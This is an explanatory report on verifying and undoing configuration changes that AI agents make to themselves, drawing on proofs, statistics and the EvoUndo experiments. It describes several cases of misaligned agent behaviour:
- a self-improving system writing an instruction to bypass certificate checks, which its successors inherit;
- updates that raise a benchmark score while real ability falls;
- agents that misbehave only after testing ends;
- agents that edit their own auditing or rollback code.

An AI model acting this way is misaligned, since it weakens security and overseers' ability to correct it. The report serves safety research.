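# Reversibility and Rollback of Configuration Changes Made by AI Agents Before Deployment

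## What agents change about themselves and what undoing it means

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, such as by reading files, running commands, sending messages or calling other services. Engineers call that software the harness. In *Exo*, Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) give the harness two jobs: to assemble the model's input, and to carry out the model's actions and observe the results. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts all code, configuration and execution logic outside the model as harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness to exclude what the agent works on, such as the codebase that a coding agent is repairing.

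Until recently, people wrote and tuned harnesses by hand. Some agents now rewrite their own instructions, tools, settings and control code, and their later work runs on the rewritten version. A lasting change of this kind is a self-modification. It may help, but it may also break something, and a broken agent is poorly equipped to repair itself. An operator or a regulator might therefore want to require the agent to show, before a change takes effect, that it can be undone or, failing that, that the system will enter a state where it does no unacceptable harm.

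### What an agent can edit

Published lists of an agent's editable parts use different wording but overlap heavily. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness^2*, make eight kinds of component editable. Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, also include routing and ordered chains of processing steps, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* adds the choice of model and its sampling settings. Merging the lists gives seven kinds of part, which together make up the agent's configuration.

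| Part | What it sets | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Time limits, retry limits, sampling temperature | Raise a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds |
| Prompts | Standing instructions that go to the model | Tell the model to treat input files as read-only |
| Tools and their descriptions | Which actions the model can take, and guidance on taking them | Add a script that checks whether a web page opens offline |
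| Routing | Which model or sub-agent handles which subtask | Send routine questions to a cheaper model |
| Processing steps ("middleware") | An ordered chain of code through which each request passes | Insert a rate limiter at the head of the chain |
| Stored memory and skills | Facts and procedures that persist between tasks | Save a procedure that worked last time |
| Control code | The program that runs the agent's loop | Change how the agent compresses a long history |

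Edits to these parts take effect at different times. In Xu and colleagues' system, the model's input at every call includes the system prompt, hard constraints, long-term memory and tool guidance, so an edit to any of them affects the next step. A skill, which is a written procedure for a specialized kind of task, loads only when the model invokes it. A faulty skill can therefore go unnoticed until a task needs it, and by then other edits may depend on it.

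Designers disagree about how much should be open to editing. In *HERA* (2026), an optimiser may rewrite prompts, memory management, skills and control logic, but not scoring rules, task specifications or execution budgets. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes an agent whose output may include a changed permission rule. The more that can be edited, the more likely it is to include the means of undoing a change. Pu, Gao and colleagues warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that an agent that can revise its own auditing or rollback procedures may weaken human oversight of every later revision.

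None of these edits changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the systems discussed here leave the weights alone. Of the 28 methods for improving a harness that Xu and colleagues compare, only HarnessX changes weights as well. When a lesson is stored as a line of text, someone can find it, see where it came from and delete it. Training the same lesson into the weights spreads it across many numbers. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry state from one task to the next, points out that only the written form allows deletion, attribution and rollback. An operator who kept the old weights file can load it again, but that discards everything the model has learned since.

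### The life of a change

Suppose an agent's calls to a slow service keep failing because they time out after 30 seconds, so the agent proposes raising the timeout to 60. Pu and colleagues divide such a change into four stages: diagnosing the limitation, proposing a revision, evaluating the proposal and implementing it. Implementation includes both activation, when the new value starts to govern the agent's behaviour, and deployment, when the changed agent is released to users or live systems. Deployment may come later than activation. An operator can deploy by staged release, giving the changed agent to a small share of users first and widening that share only if nothing goes wrong.

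*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) writes the decision to activate as a rule. Let z be the agent's stored state and u a candidate update. The next state is then

Apply(z, u) if Gate(u; v, p, ρ) = 1, and z otherwise,

where v summarises the test results, p records where the update came from and on whose authority, and ρ sets how widely the agent may reuse it. A candidate that fails the gate leaves z as it was, so there is nothing to undo. Recovery matters for the changes that the gate wrongly let through.

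*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence that an update is useful, such as good local results, from permission to reuse it more widely. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends separating the authority to approve lasting updates from the ability to propose them. An independent gate provides this separation because it decides whether an update is activated and the agent cannot edit it.

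"Before deployment" can describe two arrangements. In one, the agent makes its changes in a test environment, where each candidate becomes active, perhaps many times, before someone releases the chosen one to users. Of the 28 methods that Xu and colleagues compare, fourteen improve offline in this way, ten adapt during use, and four do both. For an agent that adapts during use, activation and deployment can happen at the same moment, and "before deployment" then covers only the time between writing a change and activating it. Krentsel and colleagues put their check in that interval. Their agent requests a replacement for its own program during a live task, and a separate guardian activates the candidate if it builds successfully.

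A test environment leaves time to rehearse both a change and its reversal, while a live task leaves much less. Xu and colleagues' system falls between the two. It tries several candidate harnesses on the task at hand and returns a single finished result. This is harmless when the task is a spreadsheet in a fresh container, but it would not be if each trial run sent a payment.

### An easy undo and a harder one

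The timeout change is very easy to reverse, provided someone saves the old value before the edit. Afterward, the configuration contains 60, and nothing in it shows that the old value was 30 rather than 10 or 45. Information saved for this purpose is called a witness. Sah and colleagues, whose paper supplies the example, add that the witness must also record whether the setting existed before the edit. If it did not, undoing the edit means deleting the entry, since writing any value into it would produce a configuration that never existed.

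Suppose the same agent inserts a rate limiter, which caps how many requests pass in a given time, at the start of a chain that runs authentication, logging and retry in that order. Every existing step moves down one place, so there is no single old value to put back. An instruction to remove the first step works only while the limiter is still first. If a later edit put a caching step before it, the undo removes the caching step and leaves the limiter running. An instruction to remove the rate limiter by name goes wrong if the chain already had another one.

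The order also changes what the system does. A limiter placed before authentication counts unauthenticated requests toward the cap, so a flood of bad logins can lock out legitimate users, which doesn't happen if the limiter comes after authentication. Restoring a snapshot of the whole chain from before the change would avoid the guesswork, but it would also remove the caching step added later. Sah and colleagues conclude that recovery here requires recording the positions in the chain before the change and restoring them in order, which takes a richer set of undo operations than the timeout needs.

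### Four ways to recover

Neither kind of undo reverses effects outside the configuration. Suppose an agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, and a payment that would have failed at 30 seconds goes through at 45. Restoring the timeout to 30 does not return the money. Every rollback has a recovery boundary, which separates the state it restores from the state it leaves unchanged. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) concludes that consequential actions also need authorisation and physical or spending limits, because rollback covers only the effects within its recovery model.

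Strictly, rollback returns the system to an earlier recorded state. A rollback path counts as verified once someone has shown, by proof or by test under stated conditions, that it restores that state. The obvious test is a round trip, in which the tester records the state, makes the change, undoes it and compares the result with the record. A single round trip is weak evidence for the rate limiter, because an undo that works when the agent writes it may fail next month if the chain has changed. The comparison also has to cover more than the visible memory or code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* requires a rollback to restore the associated indexes, dependency bindings and derived presets too.

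The agent cannot undo the payment, so it needs compensation, which is a new action that offsets the effect, in this case a refund. A reviewer can show that the refund procedure exists, that it will still work when needed, and that the result is acceptable to the people concerned. The reviewer cannot check for a return to an earlier state, because a payment followed by a refund leaves a different history from no payment. Some effects, such as a leaked password, have no adequate compensation.

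An operator may instead leave the faulty change in place and add a corrective change on top of it, which is often sensible when later work depends on the faulty change. This is the hardest of the four to verify in advance, because nobody yet knows what the correction will have to fix. At most, operators can verify that someone will still be able to write, check and activate a fix when the agent is malfunctioning.

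There is evidence that further self-improvement does not replace deliberately fixing a harmful change. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which test tasks with self-signed security certificates led a self-improving system to add a standing instruction to bypass certificate verification. Successor agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless, unseen tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

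Last, the system can enter a safe state instead of restoring anything. In a safe state it does no unacceptable harm, whether or not it still does its job. An agent with a misbehaving rate limiter might stop accepting requests, give up its credentials and alert a person. Verification has to show that the system reaches the safe state from any condition the change could have produced, including one in which the new configuration does not run at all. The trigger therefore cannot depend on the edited code. Otherwise, one faulty change can cause a shared failure that disables both the system and the means of repairing it. Stopping can also do harm, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it worse off than if it had continued.

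### Why the question arises now

Sah and colleagues trace the idea of a program that rewrites itself to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003. Language models made the idea practical. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, keeps a population of coding agents that modify their own code, and retains modifications according to how well the agents then perform. Developers have an incentive to build such systems. Xu and colleagues report gains of up to 11.5 points on a benchmark of office-style work from editing only the harness and keeping the model frozen.

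Machine-written code is also growing faster than people can comfortably read it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own count and covers all merged code, so it does not measure how often an agent changes its own harness. It does affect how far people can rely on a check before activation, because Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with what Claude writes. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that such a review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The rest would still have reached production, which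 is a reason to be able to undo changes even where the checking is good.

Comparatively little research covers rollback. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with persistent state by the operations each one covers. Of these, 269 cover retrieving stored state and 200 cover writing it. Only 27 expose any rollback mechanism, and none reports how often recovery succeeded after a corruption or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues call these numbers scoping estimates, not a census. They searched specifically for work on rollback, so the low figure does not come from looking only at mainstream research on agent memory.

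The 27 combines three different operations: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect already out in the world, such as a payment. The third matters most and is the hardest, and Ding and colleagues think the total almost certainly overstates it. However, their search ended in June 2026, so the count misses the newest systems. It also covers stored state of every kind, and a harness configuration is only part of that.

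Whether it is reasonable to require an undo procedure before a change takes effect depends on three questions. The first is whether a recovery procedure can restore the old state, and how much of what the agent has touched lies outside that state. The second is whether anyone can check a change and its undo procedure well enough to rely on the result, given that the same agent may have written both. The third is whether other fields' certification rules for safety-critical equipment suit software that rewrites itself. Some of those rules require a fallback, while others allow changes to be approved in advance.

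## What can be proved about undoing and checking a change

Two mathematical results partly answer whether an agent can show in advance that its changes are reversible. Some changes cannot be undone unless someone saved information beforehand, and no program can correctly judge every undo procedure that an agent might write. Requiring agents to show reversibility can still be workable, and these results determine what the agent has to save, which changes a gate can check completely, and how much testing the others need.

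### Restoring the old configuration

Let s be the configuration before a change and m(s) the configuration after it. An undo that works from the result alone would be a function u with u(m(s)) = s for every starting state s. No such function exists for the timeout edit, which sets the timeout to 60 seconds whether it was 30 or 45 before. Given 60, u would have to return both 30 and 45, but a function returns only one output per input. The same is true of any change that turns two different starting states into the same result, as overwriting does.

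The witness, written w(s), supplies the information about the starting state s that the result lacks. An undo exists exactly when any two different starting states that lead to the same result have different witnesses. If an agent rewrites a long memory file from scratch, the witness has to contain the whole old file, or enough information to rebuild it.

Sah and colleagues write the round-trip test as a condition:

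u(m(s), w(s)) ≃ s

The undo procedure takes the changed configuration and the witness, and its result must match the original configuration. Their full version also gives the procedure a receipt that the system writes while the change runs. For example, if a change opens a network socket, the system assigns the socket an identifier at that moment. A witness saved earlier cannot contain that identifier, so without the receipt the procedure could not identify which socket to close.

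The sign ≃ means that the two configurations behave alike, which is weaker than being identical byte for byte. A correct undo may reorder dictionary entries or give a restored file a new timestamp, and a byte comparison would reject it although these differences don't affect the agent. Sah and colleagues' verifier therefore sorts dictionary keys, replaces volatile identifiers with placeholders and compares files by a fingerprint of their contents. It keeps the order of processing steps because that order affects behaviour.

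A looser comparison creates a loophole, because whoever decides what counts as behaviour can leave out the damage. In Sah and colleagues' design, each candidate must list the parts of the state it affects. The looser comparison applies only to those parts, and everything else must match strictly. The runtime also independently determines what the change touched and rejects any candidate whose list omits something. However, the verifier checks only the final state, so it would pass an undo that switched off authentication for a second while running and then switched it back on.

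The condition must also hold in states other than the one in which the agent drafted the change. If the undo simply sets the timeout to 30, the round trip succeeds on a machine where the timeout was 30 but fails on one where it was 45. Sah and colleagues therefore require the condition to hold with at least a set probability across a range of counterfactual states, such as configurations with missing entries, conflicting tools or extra processing steps. This requirement is demanding for current models. When a model wrote one change for each of 600 tasks, 197 of the changes did their job but failed this check.

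### Effects that have left the system

Restoring the configuration s cannot undo effects outside it. Engineers of distributed systems, in which many processes cooperate by sending messages, met this limit long before AI agents existed. They save each process's state at intervals and restart a failed process from a saved copy. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (published in 2002), Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues give two examples of effects that such a restart cannot undo, a character a printer has already printed and money a cash machine has already handed to a customer.

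In the classic methods, before the system releases any output, it makes sure that it can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. Engineers call this the output commit problem. These methods don't try to undo the output's effects, and the system in effect gives up the option of returning to a time before the output. The system also saves each input before using it, because the outside world may be unable to repeat it.

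That works well for crashes, where the aim is to return to the latest good point. It works badly for a faulty configuration, because the operator wants to go back past outputs that the faulty version has already sent. *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) describes this as a conflict between two rules. A system must save enough work that users never notice a failure, but it must also lose enough work to remove the cause. If a bug corrupts the state and the program saves that state before its next output, the saved copy is corrupted too. In the paper's experiments, the two rules conflicted for more than 90% of application faults, against 3–15% of operating system faults. Those percentages shouldn't be applied to agents, but the same mechanism affects them. A bad standing instruction can govern an agent for days before anyone notices,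 while the agent keeps sending messages and saving its state.

Randomness makes recovery harder. Lowell and colleagues imagine a program that flips a coin, prints "heads", crashes, restarts from an earlier state, flips again and prints "tails". Either output alone is correct, but no correct run prints both. Similarly, a language model that samples its words may make a different decision after a rollback from the one a customer has already seen. The usual remedy is to record the result of each random choice before any output depends on it, and to replay the record during recovery.

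Messages between processes can also spread a rollback. If one process rolls back to a point before it sent a message, the receiver has to roll back too, or it will hold a message that nobody sent. Elnozahy and colleagues use the term "domino effect" for when this cascades until every process is back at its starting point. Processes avoid it by coordinating when they save their states. With agents, the equivalent of the receiver would be a sub-agent, or a second agent reading the same memory, that has already acted on a lesson written under the faulty configuration.

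Research on current agents starts from the same limit. In the formal model in *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the outside world stays in its present state when the agent rolls back. This is a reason to ask for proof of reversibility before deployment. A snapshot of a test environment can cover everything a changed agent has touched while the environment holds back its outputs, but not after the first real message goes out.

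### What Rice's theorem rules out

Suppose an agent submits a change with an undo procedure, and an independent gate must decide whether applying the change and then undoing it restores every possible starting state. If the change and the undo procedure are both ordinary programs, no gate can decide this correctly in all cases. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. For any such property, no algorithm always finishes with the right answer for every program.

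*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. The argument can be adapted to undo procedures. For any program M and input x, one can write an undo that first runs M on x, ignores the result, and then restores the saved value. This undo works from every state if M eventually stops, and never finishes if M runs forever. A gate that judged every undo correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such gate can exist.

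Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture has been unsettled since the eighteenth century. The program passed all his tests, which ran for up to a million steps.

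*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate on an agent's changes to itself can both reject every update that fails to improve the agent and accept every update that succeeds. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies, so it performs badly if the gate accepts it and would have been an improvement if the gate rejects it. A gate that makes random choices also cannot be right at least two-thirds of the time on every update. Hiding the gate's code from the agent makes such an update harder to write, but the update still exists. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, though it gives no reason to think that the person will judge correctly.

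Either half of that guarantee is easy to achieve alone. For example, a gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one. Useful gates accept some updates and reject others, and Rice's theorem does not rule them out because they drop one of its two conditions, that the checker must handle every program in a general-purpose language and that it must always answer correctly.

One option is to let the gate reject some good changes. The eBPF verifier checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel. It admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle describes the general aim as a checkable list that contains everything the gate must allow and nothing it must reject. Any other change can be on the list or left off. Another option is proof-carrying code, which requires whoever writes a program to supply a proof with it. This suits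 cases where one agent writes both the change and its undo, because the gate only has to check the proof mechanically and nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

A third option is to restrict the language in which the agent writes changes. Suppose the language has one operation, which sets a named entry to a value, and one undo, which restores what the witness recorded. If the entry had value a, the witness records a and the undo writes it back. If the entry did not exist, the witness records its absence and the undo deletes the entry. No other entry changes in either case. These two cases cover every possible configuration, so the proof that the undo restores the original configuration also holds for untested ones. Sah and colleagues use this form for the simplest operations in their recovery language, but they check their undo procedures on sampled states and do not prove them correct.

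The proof extends to sequences of changes if the undos run in reverse order. Suppose the agent makes change m₁ and then m₂. Undoing m₂ restores m₁(s), the state that the undo for m₁ requires, and undoing m₁ then restores s. Removing m₁ while keeping m₂ can fail. If m₁ raised the timeout from 30 to 60 and m₂ raised it from 60 to 90, the undo for m₁ writes 30 and so erases m₂ as well. The two changes are independent only if they touch different entries. The proof covers only a model of the configuration. If the real code that sets an entry also clears a cache that the model omits, the undo is incomplete even though the proof is correct.

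Setting a time limit also removes the impossibility, because a gate can decide whether a program misbehaves within T steps by running it for T steps. But Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, any checker that is always right must itself take roughly T steps, so it is not much faster than running the program in a sandbox. Real computers have finite memory, which makes every such question decidable in principle, although a machine with b bits of memory has 2^b possible states and the worst case takes on the order of 2^b steps.

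Worst cases may be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% of them were unsafe. Watching each program for 8 steps caught all the unsafe programs of 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones of 24 instructions. Watching for 128 steps missed none. These results are reassuring about accidents but much less so about an agent whose developers have selected it for passing the test, since selection can favour programs that misbehave after the test ends.

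The wording of a requirement also determines whether a gate can confirm compliance. Pérez-Acle shows that finite evidence can establish that a program did something, such as perform a given action before any write, and that nothing the program does later can overturn that evidence. Finite evidence cannot in general establish that a program will never do something. A gate can therefore check, for any program, a rule that the agent must save a witness before its first write, or a rule that the round trip must succeed on a named list of recorded states. It can check a rule that the undo must never fail only if the change is written in a restricted language or comes with a proof.

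### The Gödel machine and its successors

The most ambitious design for checking changes by proof predates language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the known properties of its environment, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things turn out. The searcher works through possible proofs until it proves that switching to a particular new program now yields higher expected utility than keeping the current code. The machine then switches to the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

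If the machine keeps its current code, it goes on searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better than keeping the current code must therefore account for every rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each switch is globally optimal, given the axioms and assuming they are consistent.

Schmidhuber also discusses Rice's theorem and grants that, on its strictest reading, only trivial improvements might be provable. But the theorem concerns infinite domains, and a machine with a limited lifetime deals with a limited number of events. He adds that the machine only has to prove which expected utility is higher, not calculate either one. It could show, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the negligible time the edit takes. Pérez-Acle's result on time limits doesn't contradict this, because it applies to a checker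 that must be right about every program, while Schmidhuber needs the machine to find only some useful proofs.

A machine that accepts only changes it can prove to be improvements has to ignore some real ones. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Moser and colleagues show that every gate requiring such a proof misses infinitely many real improvements, whatever fixed proof system it uses.

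The practical difficulties are more serious. Proving that a new prompt raises expected utility would require axioms that describe how a language model responds to text and what its users will ask, and nobody has such axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls the demand for proof impractical and relies on experimental evidence instead. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists two other designs inspired by Schmidhuber: Gödel Agent, which patches its own code as it runs, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to Schmidhuber's original design by keeping a formal condition for every rewrite, but the condition is a statistical certificate with a limit on the total risk of error across all changes.

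Developers who give up on proving that a change is useful may still be able to prove that it can be undone. A proof of usefulness depends on the model, the users and the tasks, but a proof that undoing a change restores the original configuration depends only on the configuration and the operations that edit it. For simple edits, this proof takes a few lines. An agent's developers could reasonably require proof that an edit is reversible while accepting test results as evidence that it is worth making.

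Test results have a weakness that proofs of usefulness would not have, and it builds up over a series of changes. Moser and colleagues give an example that does not depend on the agent scheming. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and a time limit, and the first version of an agent solves all ten correctly but too slowly to count. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Every update met the gate's criterion for acceptance. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss. To undo it, an operator would need the first snapshot, since the latest one already contains most of the damage.

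### Evidence from samples

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a procedure, called Evidence-Governed Evolution, for accepting changes based on test evidence while controlling both single mistakes and gradual decline. The agent may generate candidate changes by any method, but it has no control over the tests.

The procedure first freezes the candidate so that the agent cannot adjust it. An evaluator then scores the candidate and the current version on the same cases. The agent must not have seen these cases, because a change tuned on certain tasks will look good on those tasks whether or not it helps elsewhere. If the agent revises the candidate after seeing the results, the revised version needs new cases.

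To pass, the candidate must beat the current version by a meaningful margin on at least one main objective, with all margins fixed in advance. It must also score no more than a set amount below a fixed reference version on each protected capability. No gain in score can make up for breaking certain conditions, such as limits on which tools the agent may use. A candidate that meets every condition goes into a staged release, and the operator restores the old configuration if problems appear.

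Evaluators may be biased. A language model acting as judge may prefer the candidate's style, for instance. The procedure therefore scores a separate sample with both the everyday evaluator and a more trustworthy reference, such as an automatic verifier or a panel of people, and estimates how far the everyday evaluator exaggerates the gain. The gain that counts is a cautious lower estimate:

L = d − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − [b + √(8 ln(1/c)/k)]

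Here d is the average measured gain over n fresh cases, and b is the average exaggeration over k calibration cases. The square roots are margins for chance error, and e and c are the permitted probabilities that the respective margins are too small. The candidate passes on its main objective if L is at least the required improvement.

An agent may submit hundreds of candidates, and each test gives a useless one another chance to pass by luck. If ten useless candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. Lonkar divides a single error allowance across the whole series of tests, giving the j-th test a share proportional to 1/j². Because these shares add up to a finite total, the guarantee covers an unlimited series, but later candidates need more evidence to pass than earlier ones.

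The fixed reference prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed, as they could if each version only had to be almost as good as the last. When the operators replace the reference, the new one must pass its own test against the old one, so the total permitted loss can be calculated. With a tolerance of 0.02 for the current candidate and five past replacements at 0.01 each, the total loss since the start can be at most 0.07. This bound covers only what the evaluation measures. In Moser and colleagues' example, a reference score with the same time limit would show no loss.

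Lonkar tested the procedure in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns with ten candidates each. Each candidate was equally likely to be good, with a true gain of 0.25, or harmful, with a true loss of 0.10. The required gain was 0.05. When the evaluator exaggerated gains by 0.25, a harmful candidate appeared to gain 0.15, and a rule without the correction for bias accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidates by chance, so the uncorrected rule probably failed in every campaign that had one. The full procedure accepted no harmful candidates. When the bias was 0.10 or zero, neither did the uncorrected rule, so the correction is worthwhile only if the bias is large enough to push harmful candidates over the threshold.

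The procedure needs large samples to accept good candidates reliably. With 5,000 cases in each sample and an unbiased evaluator, it accepted only 52.6% of good candidates, while the uncorrected rule accepted all of them. With 20,000 cases, the procedure also accepted them all. Lonkar's planning figures for detecting a margin of 0.10 are about 85,000 cases per measure for the first candidate and about 232,000 for the hundredth. Most of these are calibration cases, which need the expensive reference evaluator.

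The correction also fails completely if the calibration cases are unrepresentative. In a further run, all the candidates were harmful, and the evaluator exaggerated by 0.25 on the real test but by only 0.05 on the calibration sample. Although each sample had 100,000 cases, the procedure accepted at least one harmful candidate in every one of the 3,000 campaigns, because larger samples reduce random error but do not correct for unrepresentative cases.

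Lonkar did not test a real agent and says such a test is still needed. His simulated scores were independent draws from distributions he chose, so the results confirm that the formulas work under their own assumptions. They do not show how often real evaluators exaggerate by 0.25, or whether real agents would propose enough good changes to make the procedure worthwhile. The procedure also tests whether a change is worth adopting and does not guarantee that the change can be undone. Lonkar says rollback should be a tested recovery procedure that covers tool versions, routing and the format of stored memory as well as the old configuration, but he does not say how much testing is enough.

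### How many cases are enough

Two short calculations give a sense of scale. The first concerns whether a change is an improvement. Run the old and new configurations on the same case, score each between 0 and 1, and subtract. Each difference lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, gives a limit on how far the average of n such differences is likely to stray above its true value:

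probability of straying by h or more ≤ exp(−nh²/2)

For a margin of h = 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, the number of cases n must be at least 2 ln(20)/0.05², or about 2,400. If the new configuration then scores 0.08 better on average, an operator can claim with 95% confidence that the true gain is at least 0.03. Halving the margin to 0.025 takes four times as many cases, about 9,600.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that the configuration stays fixed throughout, and that the cases come from the same mix of work the agent will handle in use. Twenty questions from one user's session are not twenty independent cases. The figure also assumes a single candidate and an unbiased evaluator, which is why Lonkar's totals are so much larger. However, Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of scores, so if a small edit leaves most scores unchanged, methods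 that use the actual spread can require fewer cases.

The second calculation gives the number of trials needed to show that an undo rarely fails. If the undo fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough successes in a row to bring this chance down to 5% or less. Showing that an undo fails less than once in 10 uses takes 29 trials without a failure. Less than once in 100 takes 299, and less than once in 1,000 takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials is three divided by the failure rate. To allow for one failure and still show a rate below once in 100, the tester would need 473 trials, and would have to set that number before testing began.

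The usual tests are small by this measure. Sah and colleagues check each undo in their main experiment on 40 states hidden from the model. Even if those states were drawn at random from the ones the agent will meet, success on all 40 would only show, at 95% confidence, that the undo fails less than about 7% of the time. The two-case proof for setting a named entry covers every state, so it needs no trials, only tests that the real code behaves as the proof assumes.

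The formula requires independent trials, which are hard to get when testing an undo. An undo is usually deterministic, so running it 299 times from the same state gives no more evidence than running it once. The trials have to start from different configurations with different edit histories. They must also resemble the conditions in which operators will use the undo, when something has already gone wrong. For example, a disk may be full, another change may be half applied, or the agent that should run the undo may be broken. Testing from 2,995 starting states drawn from normal operation shows only that the undo works on a healthy system. The trials therefore have to include deliberately broken systems, though no formula gives the right proportion of them.

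## Experiments in which models write their own undo procedures

In August 2026, Sah and colleagues tested whether an agent that can rewrite its own configuration can also write the undo for each change. In their system, EvoUndo, a language model proposes a change to a simulated harness along with a way to reverse it, and a separate verifier checks the result. Their main model usually succeeded when it had suitable operations to build an undo from. In a direct comparison, however, a simple snapshot of the affected parts worked better.

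### What the verifier checks

A candidate in EvoUndo consists of the change, a program that saves the witness before the change runs, an undo program, and a declaration of which parts of the state the change affects. If the undo fails its tests, the model gets up to four attempts to repair it. It may rewrite everything except the change, which stays locked so that the model cannot pass by substituting a change that does nothing.

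The software also checks the declaration against the effects it detects itself. Sah and colleagues tested this check on 300 complete declarations and 300 from which they had removed at least one real effect. It caught every incomplete declaration and raised no false alarms. The check covers only the state that the simulation models, so it would miss an effect on an outside service.

The verifier then runs the round trip from many starting states. The undo must work from all ten development states, whose results the model receives as feedback, and from at least 19 of the 20 states in each of two hidden sets. One hidden set varies familiar conditions, such as missing settings, extreme values and tools that already exist. The other changes the structure of the harness, for instance by putting an unexpected high-priority step at the front of the processing chain or occupying a network port. Because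 each set has its own threshold, good results under familiar conditions cannot make up for failures under structural changes.

An undo that passes this rule with the minimum of 38 successes in 40 could still fail about 15% of the time, at 95% confidence, even if the states were independent draws from real use. The hidden sets were only partly hidden in the main experiment, because each repair request included a summary score for each set, although the model never saw the states themselves.

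### Which changes failed

The model wrote one change for each of 600 tasks, with no retries. Of these, 478 did what the task required, but 197 of the 478 (41.2%) failed the recovery check. The results differed greatly between the six kinds of task, each with 100 examples.

| Kind of task | Useful, undo passed | Useful, undo failed | Change not useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Event listeners | 91 | 9 | 0 |
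| Tools | 38 | 47 | 15 |
| Several parts at once | 29 | 31 | 40 |
| Files and network resources | 26 | 35 | 39 |
| Processing steps | 1 | 75 | 24 |

Changes to plain settings produced no recovery failures, which fits the short proof that restoring a named entry works from every state. Recovery failed for 75 of the 76 useful changes to processing steps, which are the edits for which order matters.

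Much of this pattern comes from the operations available to the model. The original, narrow set could restore or delete settings, prompts, tools and routing rules. It could not put processing steps back in order, restore a listener or a file's earlier contents, or close a network connection. To find out which failures were avoidable, Sah and colleagues wrote a program that builds an undo without a language model. For each operation in the change, the program saves the old value and adds the matching reverse operation. It then runs these reverse operations from last to first.

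With the narrow set of operations, this program found a working undo for 48 of the 197 failures. With a richer set that included the missing operations, it found one for 191. It failed on the last six because of errors in its own rules, such as confusing a tool's registry name with its identifier, so those changes may be reversible too. The 41.2% failure rate therefore reflects the narrow set at least as much as the model's skill.

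### Why recovery fails

Sah and colleagues next had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, try to repair the 197 failures under four conditions, which combined a vague or detailed diagnosis with the narrow or rich set of operations. The vague diagnosis listed the affected parts of the harness and the success rates. The detailed one also included the order in which the change took effect and the exact entries that were still wrong after the attempted undo.

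| | Narrow set of operations | Rich set of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Vague diagnosis | 0 of 197 repaired | 180 of 197 repaired |
| Detailed diagnosis | 38 of 197 repaired | 167 of 197 repaired |

With the narrow set of operations, detail helped only where a solution existed. All 38 repairs were among the 48 failures that the mechanical program could also undo with that set. The other 143 failures needed the rich set. For example, a model cannot fix processing steps that are out of order without an operation that sets their order, however precisely it knows the problem.

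In an earlier, easier test, Sah and colleagues broke 120 working undos on purpose, for instance by removing the step that saves the old value. When told the type of defect, the model repaired 114 of them. Given the same kind of feedback, it repaired none of the 197 natural failures while it had only the narrow set. A reviewer who tests an undo-writing system on planted faults may therefore learn little about the faults the system will produce itself.

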